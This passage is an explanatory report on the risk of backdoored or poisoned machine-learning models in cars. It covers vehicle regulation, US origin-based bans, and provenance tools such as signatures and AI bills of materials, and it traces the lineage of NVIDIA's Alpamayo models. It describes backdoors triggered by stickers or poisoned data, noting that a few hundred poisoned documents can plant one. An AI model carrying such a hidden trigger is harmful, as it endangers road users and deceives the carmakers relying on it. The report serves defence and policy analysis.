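Even an attacker who completed that step would not need to tamper with a model, because forged commands on the car's internal network can affect the brakes directly. These commands work immediately and don't require a visual trigger such as a sticker or a yellow helmet.

### Whether anyone has attacked a car through its weights

None of these studies and reports describes a confirmed attack on a production car through a model's weights, and no such case seems to be public. The incidents from 2018 to 2025 that Plexal and GCSCC collected include no confirmed attack through a model's weights in any industry.

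This is weak evidence that it has never happened, mainly because few people are looking in the right place. Repository scanners look for code, and vulnerability databases record software flaws that someone has reported. Contestants in a two-week hacking competition have little reason to search for an unknown trigger when they can also win a prize by finding a weak password. Wang, Ning and colleagues excluded some attacks specific to automated driving from their analysis.

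A backdoor may also not have been triggered yet, or may already have caused a crash that looked like an ordinary perception error. Even if an investigator identified the backdoor, the companies involved might not publish the finding.

If half of all such attacks became public, the chance of seeing no reports after five or more attacks would be less than 5 percent. If only one in 100 became public, there could have been roughly 300 attacks before the chance of seeing no reports fell that low. Nobody knows the real rate, but the difficulty of investigating these attacks suggests that it is low.

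Attacks through model weights have probably been rare so far. Criminals usually want money, data or access, and the malicious model files and the LiteLLM attack provided these more directly than a car that ignores a stop sign would. Someone who wants to sabotage cars also has easier options, such as forged commands. A backdoor in the weights is more attractive to a patient attacker, such as a state, that wants to affect many cars at once without leaving malware for investigators to find.

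Attackers have also had few opportunities. NVIDIA did not expect the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models until around the end of 2026, so the record to date is weak evidence of what will happen once many cars share a few downloadable driving models.

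## What vehicle law and standards require of a third-party model

None of the main vehicle rules sets a test for hidden behaviour in a purchased model. Under UN, EU and Chinese rules, the carmaker must manage the risks from its suppliers and mostly decides for itself how to check a model. Starting with model year 2027, the United States bans some software because of who made it, regardless of what it does.

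| Instrument | Whom it binds | Supplier requirements | Does it reach weights? | Does it reach training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Carmakers seeking type approval | Identify and manage supplier risks | Indirectly, as part of the vehicle | Not specifically |
| UN Regulation 156 | Carmakers seeking type approval | None specific to suppliers | Yes, as software to track and protect | No |
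| ISO/SAE 21434 | Companies that adopt it or agree to it by contract | Assess suppliers and divide the security work in writing | Indirectly, as a component | Not specifically |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Companies that adopt it or agree to it by contract | Safety evidence for AI parts | Yes, for safety | Yes, for safety |
| EU AI Act | Mainly AI developers and users; few direct duties for vehicles | None directly for type-approved vehicles | Not directly | Only a public summary, for general-purpose models |
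| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, except type-approved vehicles | None for those vehicles | No | No |
| US Connected Vehicles Rule | US carmakers and importers | Exclude certain Chinese and Russian software and keep records | Unclear | No |

### UN and Chinese vehicle rules

UN Regulation 155 applies in the EU, Japan and other places that use UN type approval, and has covered nearly all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A carmaker must show how its cybersecurity management system handles dependence on contracted suppliers, and must identify and manage supplier risks for each vehicle type. The approval authority checks documents to confirm that the carmaker has collected and verified the necessary information through its supply chain.

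The regulation's list of threats includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A backdoored encoder fits this description well, so a carmaker cannot exclude it just because the text doesn't mention machine learning. But the regulation does not specify what evidence would be enough. A carmaker might present a risk assessment and a signature check on the downloaded file, and neither would reveal a backdoor that the model's developer planted.

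UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, applies more directly to weights because it defines software as digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, and weights are digital data. The carmaker must be able to identify each version, protect updates against tampering and assess whether an update affects an approved system. After a crash, the version records could show which model the car was running, but not what the model had learned. The regulation does not require the carmaker to record the model's training data.

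Most of these requirements probably do not apply to a cabin assistant that runs on a supplier's servers, because its weights are not in any of the car's control systems.

The UN rules on automated driving add little about purchased models. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, deals with cyberattacks by requiring compliance with Regulation 155. The UN's newer work on automated driving relies on audits of the carmaker's safety management and on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. A carmaker could include evidence about a model's origin in that argument, but driving tests on ordinary roads would still be unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

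China has two mandatory standards that resemble the UN regulations, GB 44495-2024 for vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 for software updates. Both have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. The cybersecurity standard requires carmakers to manage their dependence on suppliers and prescribes more technical tests than the UN regulation, but neither standard has a separate procedure for pre-trained models. China's 2023 measures on public generative AI services require providers to use foundation models and training data from lawful sources. This requirement could apply to a cabin assistant, but a model from a lawful source can still have a backdoor.

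### What the standards add

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but carmakers commonly use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. Its supplier clause has three main steps. The customer evaluates whether a candidate supplier can do the security work, states its security expectations when it asks for a quotation, and signs an agreement with the supplier that sets out who does what, which documents they will share, how they will handle vulnerabilities and when the supplier's support ends.

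These steps suit a tier-1 supplier that a carmaker pays, but they do not work for a model that an engineer downloads, because the model's developer has agreed only to a licence. The standard has a separate clause for off-the-shelf components, which include open-source software. The company that installs such a component must collect the available security documents and decide whether the component suits its purpose. If the documents are insufficient, it must do the missing security work itself.

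This could be a lot of work for an open-weight encoder, because the missing documents may include the whole training history, which the buyer cannot reconstruct. The clause also assumes that a company can use the component unmodified, but a tier-2 supplier normally fine-tunes an encoder. The supplier would then have to treat the fine-tuned encoder as a modified component and assess the changes as well.

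ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and must review within three years. It covers the development of an AI system from safety requirements to monitoring on the road. One clause treats a dataset much like an engineered part, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. A carmaker that applied this clause to a supplier's data would learn far more than it would from a typical model card.

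Another clause concerns confidence in the tools used to develop a model. ISO 26262, the older functional-safety standard, rates a software tool by whether a fault in it could introduce or hide an error, and by how likely the developer is to notice. A teacher model used for distillation would rate badly on both criteria, as would a model that labels driving clips. Under ISO 26262, a developer can justify confidence in a tool by its record of trouble-free use, but that record would not reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

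ISO/PAS 8800 mainly covers unintended failures, such as a model that performs poorly in fog. It does not account for an attacker who deliberately makes the model pass its tests. A company therefore has to combine it with ISO/SAE 21434, which covers attackers but has no detailed method for training data. Neither includes a method for finding an unknown trigger.

### Why most EU AI law stops at the car

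The EU AI Act has the most specific wording about this risk. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against data poisoning and against attacks on "pre-trained components used in training". Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from and how they prepared it.

Neither article applies directly to a type-approved car. Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from nearly all of the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until it does, a supplier of pedestrian detectors can't rely on the AI Act for rules on protecting training data, and a carmaker can't demand that protection as an existing legal duty. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the high-risk requirements therefore matters less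 to carmakers than to most other industries.

The Act can still apply to an upstream developer. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to publish a summary of their training content. They also have to give technical information to businesses that build on their models, although many open-weight models are exempt from this second duty. These rules probably cover the large language model behind a cabin assistant. Models trained only to drive could do the most harm, but they are probably too specialised to count as general-purpose.

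The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements start in December 2027, requires manufacturers to check the third-party components in their digital products and handle vulnerabilities. It excludes products covered by the EU regulation on vehicle safety. A general image encoder sold separately to many industries might fall under the Act, but the vehicle rules apply instead once the encoder is part of an approved car.

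### Software that the US bans by origin

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Connected Vehicles Rule in January 2025. BIS's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) identifies two main dangers: a foreign government could collect sensitive data from cars or manipulate them remotely. The executive order behind the rule also covers sabotage of a technology's design or integrity, which better describes a backdoor in a model's weights.

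The rule applies to US companies that make cars, import them for sale or add automated-driving software to them, and to importers of communications hardware. It does not directly regulate overseas model developers, and it exempts vehicles above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), such as heavy lorries.

BIS's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for the Connected Vehicles Final Rule* sets out the dates:

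- From model year 2027, carmakers may not import or sell cars with covered software from Chinese or Russian companies.
- From the same model year, Chinese and Russian carmakers may not sell connected cars with any covered software or communications hardware, even if it comes from elsewhere. They also may not run robotaxi services with such cars.
- From model year 2030, importers may not bring in communications hardware from Chinese or Russian companies. For parts without a model year, the date is 1 January 2029.

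Covered software is software that directly enables either a car's communications or an automated driving system. Automated driving systems start at Level 3, according to BIS officials Abbatiello, Gevarter and Zeng in *Connected Vehicles Final Rule*. BIS had considered including driver-assistance systems, but narrowed the scope after companies objected that it was too broad. A carmaker could therefore use a Chinese model in a Level 2 system, which can steer and brake at motorway speed, without breaching the part of the rule on automated driving.

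The rule probably does not cover most cabin assistants either. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule* explains that an infotainment system is likely to be covered if it contains Bluetooth or Wi-Fi parts, but that parts used only for entertainment are not covered. A language model that interprets speech uses the car's connection but does not enable it, and a model that runs on a remote server is not in the car.

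"Chinese" here describes who controls a company as well as where it is based. The regulation, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), covers companies based in China or Russia and companies elsewhere that are controlled by Chinese or Russian citizens, companies or governments. A minority shareholding can count as control if it gives the holder power over important decisions. Employing a Chinese engineer does not by itself make a company's software Chinese.

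The ban applies only to a carmaker that acts "knowingly", but this includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts. A carmaker that suspects its tier-2 supplier started from a Chinese model therefore cannot protect itself by not asking where the model came from.

### What a carmaker has to declare

A carmaker must submit a declaration of conformity to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 60 days before it first imports or sells a model year of cars with covered software. The carmaker certifies that no Chinese or Russian company designed, developed, made or supplied that software, and that it has investigated its supply chain. An officer or other authorised person signs the declaration under penalty of law. The carmaker does not have to wait for BIS to reply, though BIS may ask for the supporting evidence.

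The carmaker must file a declaration even for permitted software if that software involves a foreign interest, so a Level 3 model from a German supplier would need one. If nothing material changes, the carmaker can confirm the same declaration the next year.

The supporting records must identify the author, time, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. BIS proposed that companies submit a full bill of materials, but the final rule lets them keep their own records in any format. For a fine-tuned model, these records might show that a tier-2 supplier changed the weights in March 2026, but they need not list the clips the supplier used or the results of any backdoor scan.

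In its guide for small companies, BIS goes further than the certification itself and expects a company to confirm that there is "no opportunity for Chinese or Russian interference" in its supply chain. No carmaker could honestly confirm this for a model trained on the public web, because even if it establishes which companies supplied the model, it can't establish who wrote every page or uploaded every picture in the training data. In language models, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor.

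A software update alone does not require a new declaration. If a supplier replaced a model's weights but its legal entity and owners stayed the same, the carmaker could keep relying on the existing declaration, even though the carmaker might need to repeat all its safety tests.

### Are weights open-source software?

Whether a US carmaker may legally use an open-weight model from a Chinese developer in a Level 3 system depends on several definitions written for ordinary software.

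The carmaker first has to decide whether a model's weights are covered software. The definition refers to "software-based components" that a processor executes, and BIS would probably treat the weights and the program that reads them as one component. Someone could argue that the weights are only data because the processor executes the program, not the weights. This argument is weak, because the program cannot drive without the weights and replacing them changes what the car does.

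The rule excludes open-source software, which it defines as software whose "human-readable source code" is available in its entirety and which users are free to study, modify and redistribute. A permissively licensed open-weight model meets part of this definition, because anyone can download all the weights, change them by fine-tuning and share the result. The code that defines the network is often readable too.

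But weights, like the bytes of a compiled program, are not human-readable in any useful sense. The closest equivalent to source code is arguably the training code and data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. The likely purpose of the exclusion also counts against the carmaker. Open-source code is less risky partly because outsiders can inspect it for hidden functions, which they cannot do reliably with weights.

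A model with public weights but private training data probably does not qualify, though the text leaves the question open. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* repeats the definition without mentioning weights, and the July 2025 answers that ArentFox Schiff summarised do not address AI models. In an earlier article, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, the law firm complained that BIS had mostly restated the rule and advised companies to keep asking for opinions on particular transactions. BIS aims to answer such requests within 60 days and may publish an anonymous version.

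Even if weights count as open source, the exclusion does not cover software "modified for proprietary purposes and not redistributed or shared". A carmaker that fine-tunes a model on its own fleet data and keeps the result private therefore loses the exclusion. Compressing the model for a particular chip might also count as such a modification, and few models in real cars would then keep the exclusion.

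Losing the exclusion does not automatically make the model illegal. The carmaker would still have to determine whether a Chinese company "developed" it. The fine-tuned file comes from an American company, but most of what it contains comes from training done in China. Ordinary code raises a similar problem, and in 2024 the suppliers' association Mema asked BIS, "would the restrictions be applicable to a single line of code?" A company can at least find and replace a line of code, whereas fine-tuning may change every weight slightly while leaving nearly all of the original behaviour intact.

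The law could discourage carmakers from removing backdoors. If weights count as open source, a carmaker could install the Chinese model unchanged, but might break the law by fine-tuning the whole model on clean data, which sometimes removes a backdoor. The carmaker could regain the open-source exclusion by publishing its fine-tuned weights, but this would give away valuable work and let attackers practise on a copy.

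### The exclusion for older software

The rule also excludes software subcomponents made or supplied before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them after that date. If a model counts as a subcomponent, this exclusion would cover a Chinese model from before that date, and a US carmaker could fine-tune it itself. The exclusion would also cover closed models, because it has no condition about source code.

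This makes sense for a danger that depends on continued access, because a Chinese company that can no longer send updates has fewer ways to collect data or take control of a car. But a backdoor planted in the weights in 2025 would still work in 2027 without further access. The condition even prevents the original developer from repairing a fault, since the repaired model would lose the exclusion.

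The table applies the rule to six machine-learning models for model-year 2027 cars from a US carmaker. The entries are interpretations of the rule's text, not BIS decisions.

| Model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Chinese model for a Level 2 system | Outside the restrictions on automated driving |
| Closed Chinese model for Level 3, trained in October 2026 | Banned without an authorisation |
| Chinese open weights from 2025, fine-tuned in the US for Level 3 | Probably excluded by date |
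| Chinese open weights from June 2026, fine-tuned privately in the US for Level 3 | Unclear, and risky without an opinion from BIS |
| Level 3 model trained in the US on labels from a Chinese model | Probably allowed, since the labelling model is not in the car |
| Level 3 model with a backdoor from a German supplier | Not banned by the rule, which does not test behaviour |

### Ford's request for permission

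A carmaker can ask BIS for a specific authorisation to do something the rule bans. The application describes the companies involved, what the software does and how the applicant would limit Chinese or Russian influence over it. It can include an ISO/SAE 21434 risk assessment (TARA) or proposals for validating the software. BIS may then impose conditions such as outside audits, inspections and limits on technical cooperation. The authorisation process is the only part of the rule where technical evidence about a particular model might change the result.

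Ford has asked for authorisation to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China. According to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report from June, Ford said it develops the car's software in the US but needs approval because it installs the software in China. Ford expected to start importing the 2027 version in January. BIS does not publish decisions on specific authorisations, so outsiders may learn the result only if Ford announces it.

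The request concerns the car's software generally, not a machine-learning model, but it shows how far the rule extends beyond the company that writes the code. According to BIS's answers from July 2025, assembly, packing and testing can count as making or supplying a product, so a carmaker has to investigate them too. A US developer that sends its driving model to China for testing or conversion to run on a chip might therefore face the same question.

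Volvo Cars said in May that it had received an authorisation, which it needed because the Chinese company Geely controls it. BIS let the Chinese-owned company sell cars under conditions, so the rule is less absolute in practice than its wording suggests.

### The bill before Congress

US Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin introduced the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* in April 2026 to replace much of this discretion with a stricter law. The bill's definition of covered software "includes any machine-learning model" that directly enables decisions or control in an automated driving system. The definition does not exclude open-source software or software made before March 2026.

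Under that wording, the Chinese open-weight model would be in scope whether or not its weights counted as source code. The bill would ban software whose developer is based in China or more than 25 percent Chinese-owned, but it does not define who the developer of a fine-tuned model is. Another clause covers products renamed or altered to evade the ban, which could include a lightly fine-tuned Chinese model. Level 2 models would still be outside the definition of automated driving.

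Authorisations would also be harder to obtain. The Commerce Department would need "clear and convincing evidence" and a written risk assessment, and Congress would have 60 days to block each one. The department would also have to publish a list of what it had authorised, which BIS does not have to do now.

A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 July, according to Senator Elissa Slotkin's office (2026), but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that it would need substantial revision before it could become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). One concern was the proposed ownership thresholds, which could affect carmakers with headquarters outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). The April text set the ownership limit for a car's manufacturer at 15 percent.

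In early December, Moreno, Slotkin and two House members announced that House and Senate negotiators had reached an agreement. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes the latest House version, which covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its software ban would apply from model year 2027 and its vehicle ban from 1 January 2027. Violators could pay the greater of $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction. The restrictions would end after 15 years unless the Commerce Department extended them.

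As of 4 December, neither chamber of Congress had passed the bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). Stumpf explains in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House may consider it in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate would then have to pass it and the president sign it. If all of this happened in December, carmakers would have at most a few weeks to prepare for the ban on vehicles.

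### Is country of origin a good test?

The best argument for judging a model by its origin is that inspection cannot reliably show whether it is safe. Scanners miss some kinds of backdoor, and ordinary driving tests miss nearly all of them. It is therefore reasonable for a regulator to ask who could have been forced to compromise the model. BIS points out that Chinese and Russian law can compel companies to cooperate with the security services, and that China has already placed malware in US infrastructure networks.

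A model's origin is also easier to check than its behaviour, because a carmaker can usually find out which company sold it the model. A ban also stops that company from changing the model later through updates.

But a model's origin does not show whether it has a backdoor, so the rule can exclude a clean Chinese model and admit a compromised American one. Even without a Chinese supplier, an outsider can poison public training data from any country, a dishonest employee at a trusted company can tamper with a model, and attackers can hijack a legitimate project, as they did with LiteLLM.

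A rough calculation shows how much a ban could achieve. Suppose 1 in 100 models from suppliers under a hostile government's control has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 from other suppliers. If carmakers buy 100 models from the first group and 900 from the second, an average of 1.9 will have a backdoor. Replacing those 100 with models from other suppliers would lower the average to 1. Nobody knows the real rates, but even with a tenfold difference between the groups, about half the backdoored models would remain.

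Under the same assumptions, a model's origin would still matter after a good scan. With the 95 percent scanner from the earlier example, a model from the riskier group that passes has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of containing a backdoor, ten times the chance for other models that pass. A carmaker should scan every model and would be right to demand more evidence for those from the riskier group.

Origin is also harder to define for a model than for a part. A detector from a Swedish supplier might use an American encoder, Chinese labels and pictures from all over the world. Ownership is an imperfect guide to control. The tyre maker Pirelli warned that the US rule could block one of its products because the company had a large Chinese shareholder. The Italian government responded by limiting how many board members that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli decided to make the product in the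 US. These steps may have reduced the shareholder's influence, but nobody had to show that the product had become safer.

The bill's supporters also have economic aims. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the sponsors talk about subsidies, jobs and competition alongside national security. Protecting an industry may be a legitimate goal, but it makes the bill's scope poor evidence of how dangerous Chinese models are.

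Closed models pose a further problem for a policy based on origin. A carmaker can scan a Chinese open-weight model, compare it with earlier versions and fine-tune it, but may be unable to do any of this with a sealed unit from a supplier in a friendly country. An origin rule treats the sealed unit as safer. That may be right on average, but the carmaker is less able to detect the exceptions.

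## What a carmaker can ask a model supplier to prove

Vehicle law mostly leaves carmakers to decide how to check a bought model, so the evidence they get depends largely on their contracts. A supplier can easily prove that a file has not changed since its release. With more effort, it can show which data it used to train the model. It cannot prove that the model has no backdoor, so the contract also has to make someone responsible for the remaining risk.

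### Hashes, signatures, attestations and inventories

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash that changes completely if a single weight changes. If the buyer's hash matches the one the developer published, the buyer has the same file. But an attacker who can replace a file on a download site can often also replace the hash next to it.

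A *signature* on a model file shows that someone with the developer's private key approved that exact file. That person normally works for the developer but could have stolen the key.

A *training attestation* is a signed statement of how a model was made. It lists the hashes of the datasets, the starting model, the training code and the finished weights. Its value depends on who signs it, because a supplier that attests to its own training is only making a claim, while an outsider who ran the training knows independently what went into it.

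An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists what its author claims is in the model. It can include hashes and attestations, but people often write much of it by hand.

| What went wrong | Hash | Signature | Attestation by an outsider | AIBOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker swapped the file on a download site | Reveals it if the buyer got the hash elsewhere | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it if it contains a signed hash |
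| The supplier used a dataset it did not declare | No help | No help | Reveals it | No help |
| An attacker poisoned a dataset before training | No help | No help | Helps only after someone finds the poison | Helps only after someone finds the poison |
| The parent model has a backdoor | No help | No help | Helps only after someone finds the backdoor | Helps only after someone finds the backdoor |

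None of the four shows that the original training was honest. Even a truthful attestation of the data and code would not reveal the backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in a network's random starting numbers.

### Signing a model

A model usually comes as a folder of files, including the weights, the settings and sometimes code. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing such folders. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer contributed to it.

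The supplier runs a tool that hashes every file and signs a list of the hashes. The buyer runs the same tool to recompute the hashes and check the signature. The buyer can then detect a change to the settings that prepare camera images for the model, even if the weights are unchanged.

Developers can sign a model with their own key or use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online identity such as a company email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. Developers who monitor the log can spot signatures that someone else made in their name.

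NVIDIA announced in 2025 that it was signing the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The catalogue includes Alpamayo 1.5, although the model card there gives neither a hash nor a signature. It is unclear how many other developers sign their models. Buyers may not be checking signatures, judging by the public code that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

A signature is better evidence of a model's origin than its name and model card. For example, the text of NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* card also appears on Hugging Face under another account. Nothing suggests that this copy is malicious, but a buyer cannot tell from the card whose weights come with it.

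Each company that changes the weights also has to sign its own version. For example, the chipmaker Renesas is preparing a build of Alpamayo 1.5 for its vehicle chips, according to Renesas' *Alpamayo1.5-10B*. NVIDIA's signature would not match that build, so a carmaker would need a signature from Renesas and a record linking the build to NVIDIA's original file.

### What the two main formats contain

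Most AIBOMs use SPDX or CycloneDX, two formats that began as inventories for ordinary software. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, which added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. The security group OWASP maintains CycloneDX, which has a machine-learning format. The table lists their main fields, with some names reworded in plain language.

| What a buyer wants to know | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
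|---|---|---|
| Which model is this? | Name, version, supplier, release time, download location | Name, version, supplier, and the component type "machine-learning-model" |
| Is the file unchanged? | Hash | Hash, optional signature |
| How does it work? | Type of model, hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) | Task, learning approach, architecture, inputs and outputs |
| What is its parent? | A "descendant of" link to another model | A pedigree section that lists ancestors |
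| What did it learn from? | Notes on training and preprocessing, "trained on" and "tested on" links to datasets | A list of datasets, with owners and custodians |
| How were the data collected? | Collection process, size, sensors, known bias, noise | Description and governance of each dataset |
| How well does it perform? | Metrics and decision thresholds | Performance metrics |
| What are its limits? | Limitations, safety-risk level, degree of autonomy, use of sensitive personal data | Intended uses, technical limitations, ethical considerations |

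Both formats can describe a driving model fairly well, but most of the AI fields are optional, so a supplier can deliver a valid file that leaves out the training data and the parent model. The carmaker should therefore list the required fields in the contract instead of asking only for "an SPDX file". Neither format seems to have a dedicated field for a backdoor scan, though a supplier could report the result as a metric.

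In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extended CycloneDX to record a model's quantisation level and the type of processor it runs on. Carmakers could use these fields to tell the cloud version of a model from the one in the car. However, the test used a cancer-prediction model in a simulated medical research environment, so it provides little evidence about vehicles.

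### Who fills in the record

Writing an AIBOM by hand is slow and prone to errors and omissions. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that fills in an SPDX file automatically. The tool copies settings and test results from the software developers use to track training runs. For descriptive fields, such as a model's limitations, a language model reads the project's code and documents and writes a summary.

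In a test on eight open-source projects, AIGen produced 124 fields. Of these, 59 percent were rated perfect and 32 percent good, leaving about 11 fields with serious gaps or errors. The copied fields were consistently accurate, but the language model sometimes invented details. AIGen also relies on the supplier's own records, so it would copy a false one. A carmaker can use such a summary to decide what to ask, but should not accept it as evidence.

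AIBoMGen deals with dishonest suppliers by taking the training out of their hands. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that trains the model itself and acts as a neutral third party:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings. It cannot upload a training script or log in to the machine.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, a restricted software environment.
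3. It hashes the inputs, the finished model and the test results.
4. It puts the hashes in a signed attestation, using a framework called in-toto, and writes a signed CycloneDX file that refers to it.
5. A buyer uploads these files to the platform, which checks the signatures and compares the hashes.

Creating the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) added very little time. For five epochs, training took 13.1 seconds and creating the AIBOM took 0.39 seconds. For 100 epochs, training took 230.8 seconds and creating the AIBOM took 0.38 seconds, less than 0.2 percent of the total. These were small jobs on a single computer with a consumer graphics card.

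Hashing a carmaker's data would take much longer but would still be manageable. NVIDIA reports that its public collection of 1,727 driving hours takes up 100 terabytes. One processor hashing one gigabyte a second could finish it in just over a day. If the 115,000 hours behind Alpamayo 2 Super take up as much space per hour, hashing them would take about 77 days on one processor, or less than a day on 100. The actual time would probably be shorter, because the public collection includes lidar and radar data as well as video.

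The security results are less precise than the timings. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects changes to its files, but do not say how many attacks they tried or how many it caught. They also acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would go undetected. A backdoored starting model could also go undetected, because the platform would record its hash and continue training.

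AIBoMGen is a prototype that supports only simple classification and regression tasks in one machine-learning library, TensorFlow. Developers of driving models would find it far too restrictive because they constantly write their own training code. Other research systems allow more freedom by running the training inside protected hardware, but they require particular chips, some of which have had security flaws. AIBoMGen also does not yet link a parent model's AIBOM to those of its descendants, and a carmaker would need that link for a fine-tuned or distilled model.

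*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which different organisations sign separate statements about a dataset, the training code, the weights and the software that runs them. Each statement includes the hashes of the items it depends on. A carmaker could follow the hashes from the model file in a car back to a dataset and decide at each step whether it trusts the organisation that signed.

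Safronov and colleagues list detecting data poisoning among TAIBOM's uses, but the method only detects changes made after someone signed the data. They explain that "trusted" does not always mean "secure", and that the chain of trust depends on honest data providers and well-protected keys. They compared TAIBOM with other formats on paper and did not measure its speed or test it against attacks. SPDX 3.0 has a dataset profile, so their claim that SPDX has no dedicated description of datasets seems out of date.

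One proposal for very large datasets is to hash and sign only a sample. This saves time but weakens the proof. If the record shows which parts it covers, an attacker can alter the rest, and a few hundred altered files may be enough to plant a backdoor in the model. Hashing the whole dataset once would be safer.

### Tracing Alpamayo's ancestors

NVIDIA publishes more about its driving models than most suppliers do, so Alpamayo is a good test of how much a carmaker can learn from public records. Alpamayo 1.5, the 10-billion-parameter version from March 2026, has the clearest records.

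| Model | What the card gives | What the card leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Parent: Cosmos-Reason2. Data: 80,000 hours of driving, some of it proprietary, and 17 named public datasets | The parent's exact version, the versions of the datasets |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Parent: Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Data: 11 newly added datasets, plus those of the previous Cosmos-Reason model | The parent's exact version, proof of where the data came from |
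| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | NVIDIA's cards go no further | |

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) names Cosmos-Reason2 and gives its size as 8.2 billion parameters, but doesn't specify the exact version. In a separate table of Alpamayo models, NVIDIA calls it Cosmos-Reason2-8B. That version's model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 8B*, describes it as "post-trained based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct", a model from Alibaba. The machine-readable part of the card, in NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2*, lists the same parent model, so software could collect this link automatically.

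None of these NVIDIA model cards gives a hash for a parent model, and a name alone may not identify the right file. The Cosmos-Reason2 card dates some of its training data to 19 December 2025 and some to 10 March 2026, which suggests that NVIDIA updated the model without changing its name. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 nine days after the second date, and a buyer cannot tell from its card which version of Cosmos-Reason2 NVIDIA started from.

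According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team built the model on its own Qwen3 language model and a version of SigLIP-2, an image encoder from Google. The team trained the encoder further on data that included web images whose captions an earlier Qwen model had rewritten. Part of NVIDIA's driving model therefore appears to come from an encoder that Google trained and Alibaba adapted. Each of these companies had an opportunity to add a backdoor, although there is no evidence that any of them did.

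For the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, the record of parent models in the cards ends one step earlier. Its parent is Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, but the card for that family, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), lists no parent weights, only "Cosmos Framework" under "developed based on". The card lists Qwen3-VL as the source of about 1.1 billion synthetic captions, not as a parent. It gives a total of 393 dataset entries but lists 11 by name.

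The accompanying technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), states that NVIDIA started the Super model from existing Qwen3-VL weights and used the design of the 32-billion-parameter version. NVIDIA was probably not hiding this, since the model card links to the report. But anyone compiling an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from the model cards alone would miss a Chinese parent model. That omission could matter for a US carmaker's declaration, even if the model's age keeps it outside the ban.

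The family name "Cosmos 3" is not specific enough either. *Cosmos 3* also describes a smaller model, Cosmos3-Edge, whose language model NVIDIA trained from scratch, so two products could both list "Cosmos 3" as their parent model but come from quite different models.

The cards also show why a carmaker shouldn't rely on text that nobody outside the supplier has checked. The benchmark section for Alpamayo 1.5 still contains a note to update a number and the words "Reminder not to publish". On the Cosmos-Reason2 card, NVIDIA answers "Yes" when asked whether there is provenance for all the model's training datasets, but attaches no evidence. The latest Alpamayo 1.5 file in NVIDIA's catalogue has "fp8" in its version name, a sign that NVIDIA quantised at least part of it to 8 bits, but the card does not describe that step.

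### A specification for a bought perception model

The example specification below is for a pedestrian detector that a tier-2 supplier fine-tuned from an open-weight encoder. It is based on the attacks and tests described so far and is not an industry standard.

| Demand | Evidence | Who checks it | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | An AIBOM with the name, version and hash of every parent, teacher and labelling model | The carmaker compares hashes with the developers' own files | The supplier omits a model, or a listed parent has a backdoor |
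| Data sources | Versions and hashes of all datasets, and the names of labelling companies | An auditor inspects the data and the training records | A few hundred poisoned examples look normal |
| Safe file format | Weights in safetensors, with readable code for the network | The carmaker's security team reviews the code and loads the model on an isolated machine | The weights themselves contain a backdoor |
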